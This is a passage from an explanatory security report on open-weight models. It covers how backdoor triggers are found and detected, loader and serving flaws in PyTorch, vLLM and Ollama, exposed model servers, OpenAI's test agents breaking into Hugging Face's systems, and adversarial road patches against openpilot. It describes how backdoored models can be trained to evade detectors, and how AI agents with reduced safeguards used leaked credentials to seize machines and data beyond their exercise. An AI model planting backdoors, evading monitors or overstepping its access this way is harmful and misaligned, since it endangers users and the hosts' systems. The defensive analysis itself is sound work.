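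Suppose the trigger is three words in a fixed order, each drawn from a list of 10,000. There are 10,000³, or one trillion, possible triggers. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. At one test a second, those million tests would take about 12 days, and trying every possible trigger would take more than 31,000 years.

Longer prompts help only a little. A prompt of 1,000 random words contains 998 runs of three consecutive words. If the trigger works anywhere in the text, a million such prompts together have about a 0.1% chance of containing it. The tester also has to notice the triggered output, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a program with a subtle flaw.

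The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, and many backdoors are less precise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted triggers often work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a random search much easier:

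| What sets off the backdoor | Chance in one three-word test | Chance in a million tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three words in order | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| Any two of them in the right positions | 3 in 100 million | 3% |
| One particular word in any position | 3 in 10,000 | Almost certain |

A defender can't count on a backdoor reacting to text that only resembles its trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly stayed inactive when the researchers used a similar-looking trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker could deliberately train a model not to react to similar triggers.

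A trigger can also be a topic, a date, an author or, in AISLE's case, the software project that a file belongs to, rather than a fixed phrase. Random strings of words are the wrong test for such triggers, but a company that works on the project might set off the backdoor on its first day using the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is spread over several messages in a conversation, and others that become active only when someone fine-tunes the model. Testing the model before fine-tuning would miss the second kind, however many prompts the tester tried.

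### What each check needs

Users have four main ways to look for hidden changes. They differ in what the user needs and in whose changes they can reveal.

| Check | What the user needs | Changes by a republisher | Changes by the original developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes | The developer's hash, from a trusted source | Reveals any change | Reveals nothing |
| Compare weights | A trusted copy of the original | Reveals where and how much | Reveals nothing, unless a clean earlier version exists |
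| Scan internal activity | The weights | Finds some backdoors | Finds some backdoors |
| Test behaviour | The ability to send prompts | Finds some backdoors | Finds some backdoors |

### Comparing hashes

Comparing hashes takes little effort and almost never fails for technical reasons. Changing even one of a model's weights will almost certainly change the file's hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file match the original's hash under a modern algorithm such as SHA-256. Mistakes are more likely to come from the user. Tanveer points out that a hash from the same untrusted page as the file shows only that the download matches what the page offered. The user needs to get the hash from the developer or check a digital signature that shows who issued the file.

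A hash check also flags harmless changes, since a compressed or converted copy has a different hash from the original. An organisation that needs a smaller model can download the original, check its hash and compress it in-house.

Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes Semgrep's researchers as saying that a model's weights reveal little about its behaviour. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the problem is integrity: users need a verified history of the model, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of tampering. This is right for a republished copy, because a user who can prove that the file has changed can reject it without understanding the change. But if the developer trained the model on poisoned data, the developer's signature will still be valid and the hash will still match. Reproducible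 training would help, but it isn't yet possible for large models.

### Comparing weights with a trusted original

A user who has the original weights can subtract them from a suspect model's weights and look for unusual changes. Tanveer compared the large tables that store the weights row by row and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. In Phi-2, which had seemed unchanged on the test passages, the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average. The comparison flagged both edited tables.

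Tanveer also tried to hide the edits by limiting the largest changes, spreading the changes over more rows, or both. None of the nine completed attempts produced the planted output, but an attacker with a better method or more time might succeed.

Tanveer compared three altered copies of Llama 3.2 3B with the original: one with a directly edited backdoor, one with a backdoor trained in with poisoned examples, and one with ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison can't distinguish a malicious change from a harmless one. He also generated 39 outputs from each backdoored copy to see whether they would reveal what he had planted.

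| Copy | Largest change, in standard deviations | Outputs containing the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Edited backdoor | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Trained backdoor | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | Not reported |

The comparison flagged all three copies, but the trained backdoor looked almost the same as harmless fine-tuning. Weight comparison therefore works best when the user expects an exact copy. A hash would also reveal the change in that case, but weight comparison shows where the change is.

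*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors by comparing a suspect model with other fine-tuned models that are known to be clean. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper. It also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained more gently than the clean models used for comparison. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

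Zero false alarms among six models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 39% (at 95% confidence). Results were also less clear-cut for other model families. On SmolLM2, the family used to develop the method, backdoored models scored at least 2.2 times the alarm threshold. On Qwen, the lowest score for a backdoored model was 1.34 times the threshold, which the researchers had set using a single clean model. To use the method, a company would need clean models fine-tuned from the same original, and it may have to make them itself.

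### Scanning a model without the original

In February 2026 Microsoft published a backdoor scanner that needs neither the original model nor any knowledge of the trigger. Models often memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, and will repeat fragments of them when prompted with the formatting markers from their chat template. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for strings that recur. It then tests whether the model's attention concentrates on each string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the string makes the output unusually predictable. Because inexact triggers often work, the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole string.

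Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes its false-positive rate as low, but gives no figure in the announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produce varying insecure code. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

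The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Tanveer found no trace of the backdoor in 39 outputs from his directly edited model, perhaps because it had no poisoned training examples to memorise. Most outputs from the model he backdoored through training contained the planted phrase, but none contained the trigger. Neither experiment ran Microsoft's full scanner, so the results show a weakness in its first step but not its error rate.

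Tanveer built a scanner that tries rare and special tokens in various contexts and checks the output for suspicious requests, such as a request to launch a program. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

If only the strongest label counts as an alarm, the scanner missed one of the five backdoors and raised no false alarms. If "suspicious" also counts, it caught all five but raised a false alarm for every clean model, because it never cleared any model as safe. Tanveer refined the rules using some of these models, and several of the backdoored ones were variants of each other, so the scanner could perform worse on unfamiliar models. Because the strongest label depends on finding a suspicious action, a model whose backdoor only makes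 it give bad advice would probably not receive that label.

### Catching the trigger while the model runs

An organisation that can't find a trigger in advance can try to detect when someone uses it. As in the experiments on transfer, researchers can train a probe, here to recognise the internal activity that comes before the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, meaning that they rate a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes worked without examples of the trigger.

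*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. The researchers knew the triggers and could use them to find the relevant internal signals, which a user who has just downloaded a model can't do.

Other detectors flag any unusual internal activity, without being trained on examples of backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that two of these did little better than chance on language-model backdoors, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. All the existing methods in its comparison did worse when the researchers had trained the model to disguise its internal activity. An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can train the model in the same way before publishing the weights.

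A detector with a very high score can still be hard to use. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which contain the trigger, and its detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to find the ten real attacks among about 10,000 false alarms.

*SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggered backdoors using a second model that many services already run for speed, so it doesn't need to read the main model's internal activity. This small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger changes the main model's behaviour, the main model rejects far more of the proposals. In the main experiments, the test missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests. Most false alarms came from short answers. The test assumes that the draft model is clean. If both models have learned the same backdoor, they will agree on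 the malicious answer, so using a draft model from the same developer weakens the protection.

### Testing behaviour more cleverly

A tester who can only send prompts can still improve on random testing. Repeating one prompt finds little, because the repeats add no new text that might contain the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next prompt, which produces many different inputs. The paper shows that this gives the tester more chances to find a trigger. It also makes ordinary text more likely to look suspicious at some point, which caused both false alarms in the experiments.

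The method also works on closed models. But it relies on the model happening to come close to its trigger, and a rare three-word phrase may never come up. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against backdoors triggered by common topics than against those triggered by an arbitrary password.

### When the original developer planted the backdoor

Of these checks, only scans and behavioural tests can reveal a developer's own backdoor without a clean earlier version, and both miss some cases. The theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor. An organisation could train the model further on clean data to try to weaken any hidden changes, but Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in an earlier Anthropic study.

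A fully open model gives the user more to examine. Zingg and colleagues suggest searching the published data and repeating parts of the training to see whether the results roughly match. But a few hundred poisoned documents are easy to miss among billions, and a rough match doesn't rule out a small change. Even a user who finds the poisoned documents may be unable to prove who planted them, because the developer can say they were already on the web when it collected the data.

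## Software flaws, malicious files and exposed servers: vulnerability records, scans and incident reports

A backdoor in a model's weights does nothing until its trigger appears, but a malicious model file can do damage while the computer is still loading it, even if the model inside is ordinary. Errors in the framework that serves a model may also let an attacker read the server's memory or run commands on it just by sending a request.

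Much of the evidence comes from public vulnerability records. Each describes a reported flaw, usually under a number in an international catalogue called CVE. Most include a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage it could do. A high score doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

### Files that run instructions when they load

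Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects such as a model's weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some instructions call functions chosen by whoever made the file. These functions normally put the weights back into tables, but an attacker can choose one that starts a program to copy the user's passwords. That program has the same permissions as the person or service that loaded the file, and it runs before anyone has asked the model a question.

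*ShadowMQ*, a report on flaws in AI servers by Oligo Security, which sells security software, describes pickle as fine in a tightly controlled setting but dangerous for data that arrives over a network. A programmer can safely reload a model they saved the day before, but loading the same kind of file from a stranger on a model hub can run any code the stranger put in it.

Some models also come with ordinary Python code, often because their design is too new for the framework to support. The software that loads the model normally does not run this code unless the user turns on a setting.

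The setting has not always worked. A flaw in vLLM, a popular framework for serving language models to many users at once, let a model get around it (CVE-2025-66448). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the attacker needs two repositories. The victim loads a harmless-looking model from the first, and its configuration makes vLLM run code from the second. The flaw could affect any program that used vLLM's tools to read a model's configuration, including automated tests on a developer's machine. vLLM's maintainers have since fixed the loading code.

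### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch, a framework that many developers use to train and run models, has long saved models in a format based on pickle. To make loading these files safer, PyTorch's developers added a "weights only" mode, which accepts the instructions needed to rebuild weights and rejects most others. PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe, so developers who knew the danger of pickle had good reason to rely on it.

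In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run commands even in this mode. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, says people were using the mode to avoid such attacks. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

Users who installed the update were still exposed to another flaw in the same mode, which PyTorch disclosed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run the attacker's code. The loader accepted instructions for filling in a dictionary (a Python table of names and values) even when the object was not a dictionary. According to GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), it also failed to catch files that contained a different amount of data than they stated. NixOS, which tracks flaws in the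 software it distributes, lists version 2.10.0 as the fix and all earlier versions as affected.

To exploit either flaw, an attacker has to get a person or an automated service to load the file. But the first flaw was rated 9.3 in severity on the assumption that no user has to do anything, and the second was rated 8.8 on the assumption that one does. The ratings also come from different versions of the scoring system, so they are a poor guide to which flaw was worse.

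### What can go wrong with a file of numbers

Other formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. GGUF, which is common for compressed models on personal computers, works in a similar way but also stores settings such as the model's tokenizer. Neither format has an instruction for calling a function. (A backdoor in the weights survives conversion to either.)

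The software still has to read the header, which may contain false information. Suppose the header of a 2,000-byte file lists a block of weights that begins at byte 1,000 and is a million bytes long. A loader that checks this against the file's actual size will reject the file, but one that skips the check will read past the end, through 999,000 bytes of whatever else is in memory.

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, had this kind of flaw in its GGUF loader before version 0.17.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) explains that an attacker could send the server a GGUF file with a false position and size for a block of weights and obtain the contents of the server's memory, which could include other users' requests or passwords. The attacker didn't need to log in or trick anyone into choosing the file.

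The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported in May 2026 that a flaw in Ollama likely affected more than 300,000 servers. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) notes that many people use a documented setting that opens it to other machines. An attacker on the internet could reach only servers opened this way.

This flaw leaked data but did not let the attacker run commands, so moving from pickle to a simpler format does reduce the danger. But a format can be risky even when the software reads it correctly. HDF5, an older format for scientific data, allows some of a file's contents to be stored in another file on the same computer. In *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, the HDF Group, which maintains the format, says this is useful in controlled environments. It is risky when a stranger supplies the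 HDF5 file and the program reading it has access to secrets, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### One mistake in several frameworks

Large models often run on several computers that exchange messages. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's set of tools for building applications on its models, received such messages through a function in the messaging library ZeroMQ that unpacks them with pickle. Llama Stack didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could connect to it could send one that ran commands on the machine.

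The researchers then found nearly the same mistake in other frameworks. The table combines their November 2025 account with version numbers from DigiconAsia.

| Software | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Version 0.0.41 replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default |
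| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Version 0.18.2 checks that the sender has a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format |
| SGLang | Reported to its maintainers | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Reported as unpatched | No fix |

Oligo Security blames the flaw on copied code. Copying is clear in SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and in Max Server, which borrowed from both. Oligo gives no such detail for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose programmers may have made the mistake independently, since the function is convenient and its documentation gave little warning.

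Copying code makes its flaws harder to remove. If SGLang's developers had used vLLM's code as a separate package, they could have gotten the fix by updating the package. Developers who paste code into their own project have to notice the fix and apply it themselves. Tools that check a project's list of packages against known flaws also won't find the pasted copy.

The flaw was less dangerous to vLLM users than the word "critical" in Oligo's report suggests. vLLM's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), places the flaw in the secondary machines, which connect to a main one. An attacker who had already taken over the main machine could use the flaw to take over the others, and someone already on the same network might redirect their traffic to a hostile machine. DigiconAsia adds that the old vLLM engine remains vulnerable, so users who switch back to it are no longer protected.

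Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet by searching for the bytes the library sends at the start of a connection. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo said only that some of these connections clearly belonged to working AI servers, so the total is not a count of vulnerable models.

### From a broken picture to control of a server

CVE-2026-22778, a flaw that vLLM disclosed in 2026, was more serious for servers on the internet. It combined two errors, neither of which would have been enough on its own.

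Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that an attacker who can corrupt the memory doesn't know which position to target. But when someone sent vLLM an invalid image, its error message included one of these positions. Debian's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this cut the number of positions an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight.

The second error was in software that vLLM used to decode video. A malicious file could make this software write data past the end of its allotted memory, and the attacker could use the leaked position to work out where that data would land. Together, the errors let the attacker run commands on the server. They affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1, which fixed the problem.

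GitLab's copy of the advisory says that the attack worked before the server had checked the sender's identity, and that servers without a video model were safe. A company that used vLLM to serve a private video model was just as exposed as one serving a model with public weights, and an attacker who took over its server might have been able to copy the private weights.

### Who gains from reading the code

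Three parties, including a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, independently reported another vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-47277, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026). vLLM again unpacked messages with pickle, this time on a connection that was supposed to be private but also accepted traffic from other networks. The maintainers fixed the flaw by restricting the connection to the private network the user had specified.

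This supports Raymond's argument that many readers will find a bug, at least in a busy project. But if three well-meaning readers found the same flaw separately, a criminal could have found it too. Oligo's researchers could trace the messaging mistake from project to project because the code was public, and an attacker could have done the same.

When a fix is published, users can install it, but attackers can also compare the old and new code to see what was wrong, then look for servers that haven't been updated. Whether users or attackers benefit more depends largely on how quickly users install the fix.

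The records don't show whether open frameworks are less secure than closed ones. Outsiders can inspect vLLM and publicly report the errors they find, but few can inspect the software a closed developer writes for its own servers, and errors its staff find may never get a CVE number. The public records are incomplete for open software too. Oligo Security describes known flaws that persist without a CVE number, and a company that checks its software only against the CVE catalogue will miss them.

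### What file scanners miss

Model hubs scan uploaded files to protect people who download them. A scanner for pickle files can list the functions a file would call, without running them, and check them against a list of dangerous ones. An attacker may be able to evade this check by finding an unlisted function that does the same job as a listed one. A scanner that permits only approved functions is harder to evade, but it also flags harmless files that use other functions.

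As with detectors for backdoor triggers, most flagged files can be harmless even when the false-alarm rate is low. The number of flagged files is a poor measure of the danger until someone has examined them.

The flaws described above suggest other ways to evade a scanner. PyTorch's restricted mode, which filtered pickle instructions as a file loaded, failed twice. In the second case, the file misused instructions that the filter allowed, so a scanner that looked only for dangerous functions might have missed it. In the vLLM configuration flaw, the repository that the victim chose held only a pointer to the malicious code. A malicious HDF5 file need not contain any code.

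Another method is to monitor the computer while it loads the file. Oligo Security says its product detects when unpacking a pickle file starts another program or does something else suspicious. This could catch attacks that disguise the file's contents, but the company gives no rate of false alarms or missed attacks. Users can also load an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection, which limits the damage if the scanner was wrong.

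### Model servers open to the internet

An attacker doesn't need a software flaw to use a server that answers everyone. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a search for such servers by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they scanned for internet addresses where Ollama replied, and recorded which models each server offered and what those models could do.

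They made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. China had the largest share, a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some servers were in data centres, while many others were on home or telecom networks.

| What the scans found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Seen more than 100 times | 13% |
| Seen only once | 36% |
| Advertised the ability to call tools | 48% |
| Could process images | 22% |
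| Used the same 4-bit compression format | 48% |
| Had standard "uncensored" instructions | At least 201 |

The total of 175,108 covers the whole period, so the number of servers open on any one day was much lower. About 63,000 appeared only once. If the scanners identified servers by address, they would also have counted some more than once, because home internet connections change address from time to time. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times, which is a better estimate of how many an attacker could rely on. Of the full total, about 5,000 were highly capable and reachable 87% of the time on average.

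SentinelLABS considers tool use the most severe risk, because a model connected to tools can run programs or read files. The 48% figure doesn't show how many servers had models connected to tools in this way. To use a tool, a model writes a request, and in Ollama the application that sent the prompt normally carries it out. A stranger who connects directly to the server would therefore usually receive only the written request. Tool use becomes dangerous when the exposed server is part of a larger system that acts on such requests, and the scan could not count those systems.

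Some servers offered a chat model together with a model for searching text, a combination that companies use to answer questions from their own files. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that outsiders might be able to extract those files, but the files may be in a separate database that they can't reach.

Anyone who can send prompts to an open server can steal its computing power to write spam or fraudulent messages, while the owner pays for the electricity. The misuse doesn't go through an account with the model's developer, so the developer can't detect it or close an account to stop it.

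The SentinelLABS study also warned that so many similar installations could share a single weakness, such as an error in how a compressed model handles certain text. The Ollama flaw disclosed four months later was in the loader rather than a model, but every server running an old version shared it, whatever model the server offered.

### Selling access to other people's servers

HackingPassion, a security blog, describes a criminal business built on exposed servers. Automated programs search the internet for Ollama servers and send each one a simple question, such as how many states the United States has. Servers that answer go on a list, which supplies a marketplace run by someone using the name "Hecker". Researchers call this kind of theft "LLMjacking".

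The blog is a weak source. It says that Ollama's default settings expose the server to the internet, which is wrong according to both SentinelLABS and the vulnerability record. It also says that the number of exposed servers grew from about 1,000 in mid-2024 to 175,000, but the later figure is a total over 293 days and may not be comparable with the earlier one. Its account of the marketplace is plausible, because an open server takes no skill to use and its computing power can obviously be resold. However, the blog doesn't establish how many servers the business used or how much it earned.

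Criminals have also taken over AI machines to use their hardware rather than their models. Oligo Security cites a campaign called ShadowRay, in which attackers installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' graphics processors.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the best-documented attack on AI infrastructure in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity exercises, and they were looking for material that would help them solve the exercises.

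The agents entered through datasets. Hugging Face automatically opens uploaded datasets on machines called workers so that visitors can preview them. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how the agents combined several weaknesses.

| Weakness | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| Users had left login credentials in public places, including 14 in one public dataset | The ability to publish files on the hub |
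| Workers followed references from HDF5 files to other files | Secrets stored on the workers |
| Workers ran commands hidden in a dataset's configuration | Control of 41 workers |
| Credentials on the workers also opened other systems | Access to further machines and private data |

The third weakness was a template injection. A template is text with blanks for a program to fill in, and some template systems can also run small pieces of code. Hugging Face's software ran code from a stranger's template without isolating it. Web developers have known about this type of error for years.

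Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, described two paths that let the attacker run code: a dataset loader that accepted remote code and the template injection. According to the later accounts from OpenAI and The HDF Group, the HDF5 files exposed secrets but did not run code, while the template injection did. These accounts are more detailed, and Hugging Face was still investigating when it wrote its disclosure.

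The agents used the workers to gain full control of at least one of the larger machines hosting them. They also reached several clusters (groups of computers managed together). OpenAI's summary describes their access to one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's, but its detailed timeline describes that access as read-only. In another cluster, they created a program with high privileges. They went from running code on a single worker to this level of access in under 13 hours.

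The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They altered one private repository and proposed adding the change to the company's code, but the change never reached the live service.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. These failures did little to protect Hugging Face, since automated agents can keep trying with almost no effort.

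The worst outcome for people who use the hub would have been a hidden change to a popular model. Someone with control of the hub might be able to replace both a model and the hash that users check it against. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software packages were clean, but these are the company's own findings, made within days of the attack. OpenAI's later account describes no such tampering either, although the agents did use public datasets on the hub to pass commands and store stolen data.

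OpenAI and Hugging Face had different reasons to present the incident favourably, so the points where their evidence matches are especially credible. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face has also closed the code-execution paths and rebuilt the compromised machines.

### Openness or ordinary error?

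One test of how much these cases depended on openness is whether they could have happened if no developer had published weights.

| Case | Possible without open weights? | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch loading flaws | Yes, but with far fewer chances to use them | Errors in a filter for pickle files |
| Unsafe messaging in several frameworks | Yes | A convenient function that trusted its input |
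| vLLM image and video flaw | Yes | A leaked memory position and a decoding error |
| Ollama memory leak | Unlikely on this scale | A missing check on a block's size |
| Exposed and resold Ollama servers | Unlikely on this scale | A setting that opened them to the internet |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Leaked credentials and unsafe handling of datasets |

Unlike the transfer attacks and the removal of safeguards, these attacks did not require anyone to study a model's weights. Their immediate causes would be familiar to a security engineer who had never worked with AI. The models that attacked Hugging Face were an internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and neither was open-weight.

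Open weights increased the opportunities for attack in half of the cases. People load files from strangers because so many useful models are available to download, and Ollama exists to run such models. Separately, public code allowed programmers to copy the unsafe messaging code and researchers to find the copies. Researchers or companies chose to publish these cases, so the three-to-three split in the table does not show how common each kind is among all attacks.

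Openness matters more after someone discovers a flaw. A closed developer that finds an error in its serving software can update all its servers, perhaps within hours. Each Ollama server in the SentinelLABS study has an owner who must learn about the problem and install the update. Many of these servers are on home networks, where no security team has the authority to step in, and the researchers couldn't determine the network type for nearly a fifth of them.

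## Case studies of systems where failure is costly

In most of the language-model experiments described so far, the attack only produced a harmful answer. An attack can do more damage when the model is used to steer a car, report suspected criminals or help choose military targets. Researchers have attacked openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, and Autopilot, Tesla's closed equivalent. They have also attacked NeuralHash, an image-matching model that Apple announced in 2021 for finding child sexual abuse material.

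| System | How the researchers could examine it | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot | Comma.ai publishes it | The attack's effect, replayed inside a moving car |
| Tesla Autopilot | They gained full control of the car's computer | Stickers on a road |
| NeuralHash | They extracted it from a Mac | Altered pictures, run through the extracted model |

### Designing a road patch on openpilot's own model

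openpilot runs on a small device behind the windscreen, which watches the road through a camera and controls the car's steering and speed. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, give it more than 10,000 users and over 300 supported car models. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

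Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tried to make openpilot leave its lane before the driver could react. They designed road patches whose markings looked like ordinary dirt. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the car 0.735 metres off its path on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of driver reaction time. These distances are enough to cross the lane boundary.

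A single misread camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph, because openpilot can change the steering angle by only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. The patch therefore has to fool the model in consecutive frames, while the car's movement keeps changing the camera's view.

The researchers therefore calculated where each steering error would take the car and redrew the camera's view from there. They adjusted the patch so that it would mislead the model from the new position too, and repeated the process. Each adjustment used gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with the model's weights. The part of openpilot that turns lane lines into steering commands doesn't allow such calculations, so the researchers pursued the simpler goal of bending the lane lines that the model detects.

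### From recorded drives to a moving car

Sato and colleagues tested the attack in four settings, each with a different mixture of real and simulated parts.

| Test | What was real | What was simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | The road footage and openpilot's model | The patch and the car's response | 97.5% to 100% success, in about 0.9 seconds on average |
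| Printed road at 1:12 scale | The printed patch, the lighting and openpilot's camera | Nothing, but the camera stood still | openpilot steered 24.5° left, compared with 0.9° right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | openpilot's software | The road, the patch and the car | The car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions |
| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | The car and its safety features | The patch's effect on lane detection | The car hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in 0 of 10 without the attack |

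The researchers never drove a car over a printed patch because they had no access to a private test track, and putting a patch on a public road would have been illegal and dangerous. The miniature road test partly makes up for this, because the printed patch produced almost exactly the steering angle they had designed (23.4°) and kept working in 12 lighting conditions. A crash on a real road is therefore plausible, but the 97.5% figure comes from patches drawn into recorded footage and could be lower for printed ones.

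The Camry's own safety features didn't prevent any of the ten collisions. Its lane-departure warning didn't sound because it relied on the lane detection that the attack had misled. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues think Toyota set the brakes to act only when a crash is almost certain, to avoid sudden stops in normal driving. Cardboard boxes may also be a poor substitute for a truck, so the brakes might work better with a real obstacle.

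Drivers might not notice the patch in time either. Even with the most visible version, fewer than a quarter of the 100 people who looked at pictures from the driver's seat said they would take over.

The researchers also tried five ways of cleaning up the camera image before it reaches the model. At settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack still worked at least 99% of the time. Stronger settings blocked more attacks but made openpilot leave its lane on some ordinary drives.

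### How much did access to the model help?

Sato and colleagues compared their patches with a cruder attack, a plain white line across the same area of road. They tried many positions for the line and kept the best, a search that required test runs of openpilot but no gradients. On the largest area tested, the line worked in 54% of scenarios and the patch in all of them. On the smallest, the line worked in 2.5% and the patch in 66%. Access to the weights therefore helped most when the area was small.

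Patches designed for one version of openpilot worked on another 63% of the time on average. The researchers tested three versions whose lane-detection models had very different designs, and patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the version they were designed for. Comma.ai made all three versions, however, so the 63% figure may overstate how well patches would transfer to another company's cars.

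The researchers chose openpilot partly because it was the only lane-centring system on the market with public code. Other systems are harder to study, so the lack of similar results for them is only weak evidence that they are safer.

### Closed systems and the companies' replies

Attackers can get at even a closed driving model by buying or renting a car that runs it, but they have to break into the car's computer first. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, described an attack on Tesla's Autopilot that began with full control of the car's driving computer. The researchers then used stickers on the road to mislead Autopilot's lane recognition, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers created false lane lines only where the road had no real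 ones.

Tesla replied that it had already fixed the software vulnerabilities in updates in 2017 and 2018. It dismissed attacks that alter the car's surroundings as "not a realistic concern", citing the driver's role, according to Slashdot's *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot into steering into oncoming traffic*. Comma.ai also relies on the driver. Its page *What is openpilot?* tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and says the device monitors their attention. This is general guidance rather than a reply to the study, and it doesn't solve the problem of an attack that takes effect in 0.9 seconds when a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react.

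Sato and colleagues (2021) report in slides for a conference talk that they had told 13 makers of lane-centring systems about the attack by July 2021, and that ten had replied and begun to investigate. The slides don't name the companies or give the outcome of any investigation. The researchers suggest that manufacturers at least list dirty roads and road patches among the conditions their systems can't handle. None of the 11 companies whose manuals they checked had done so.

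Researchers later found weaknesses in other consumer vehicles. UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had used cheap attacks to hide traffic signs from some cars and make others detect signs that weren't there. These attacks could make a car speed or brake suddenly.

### Does a misled model always mean a misled car?

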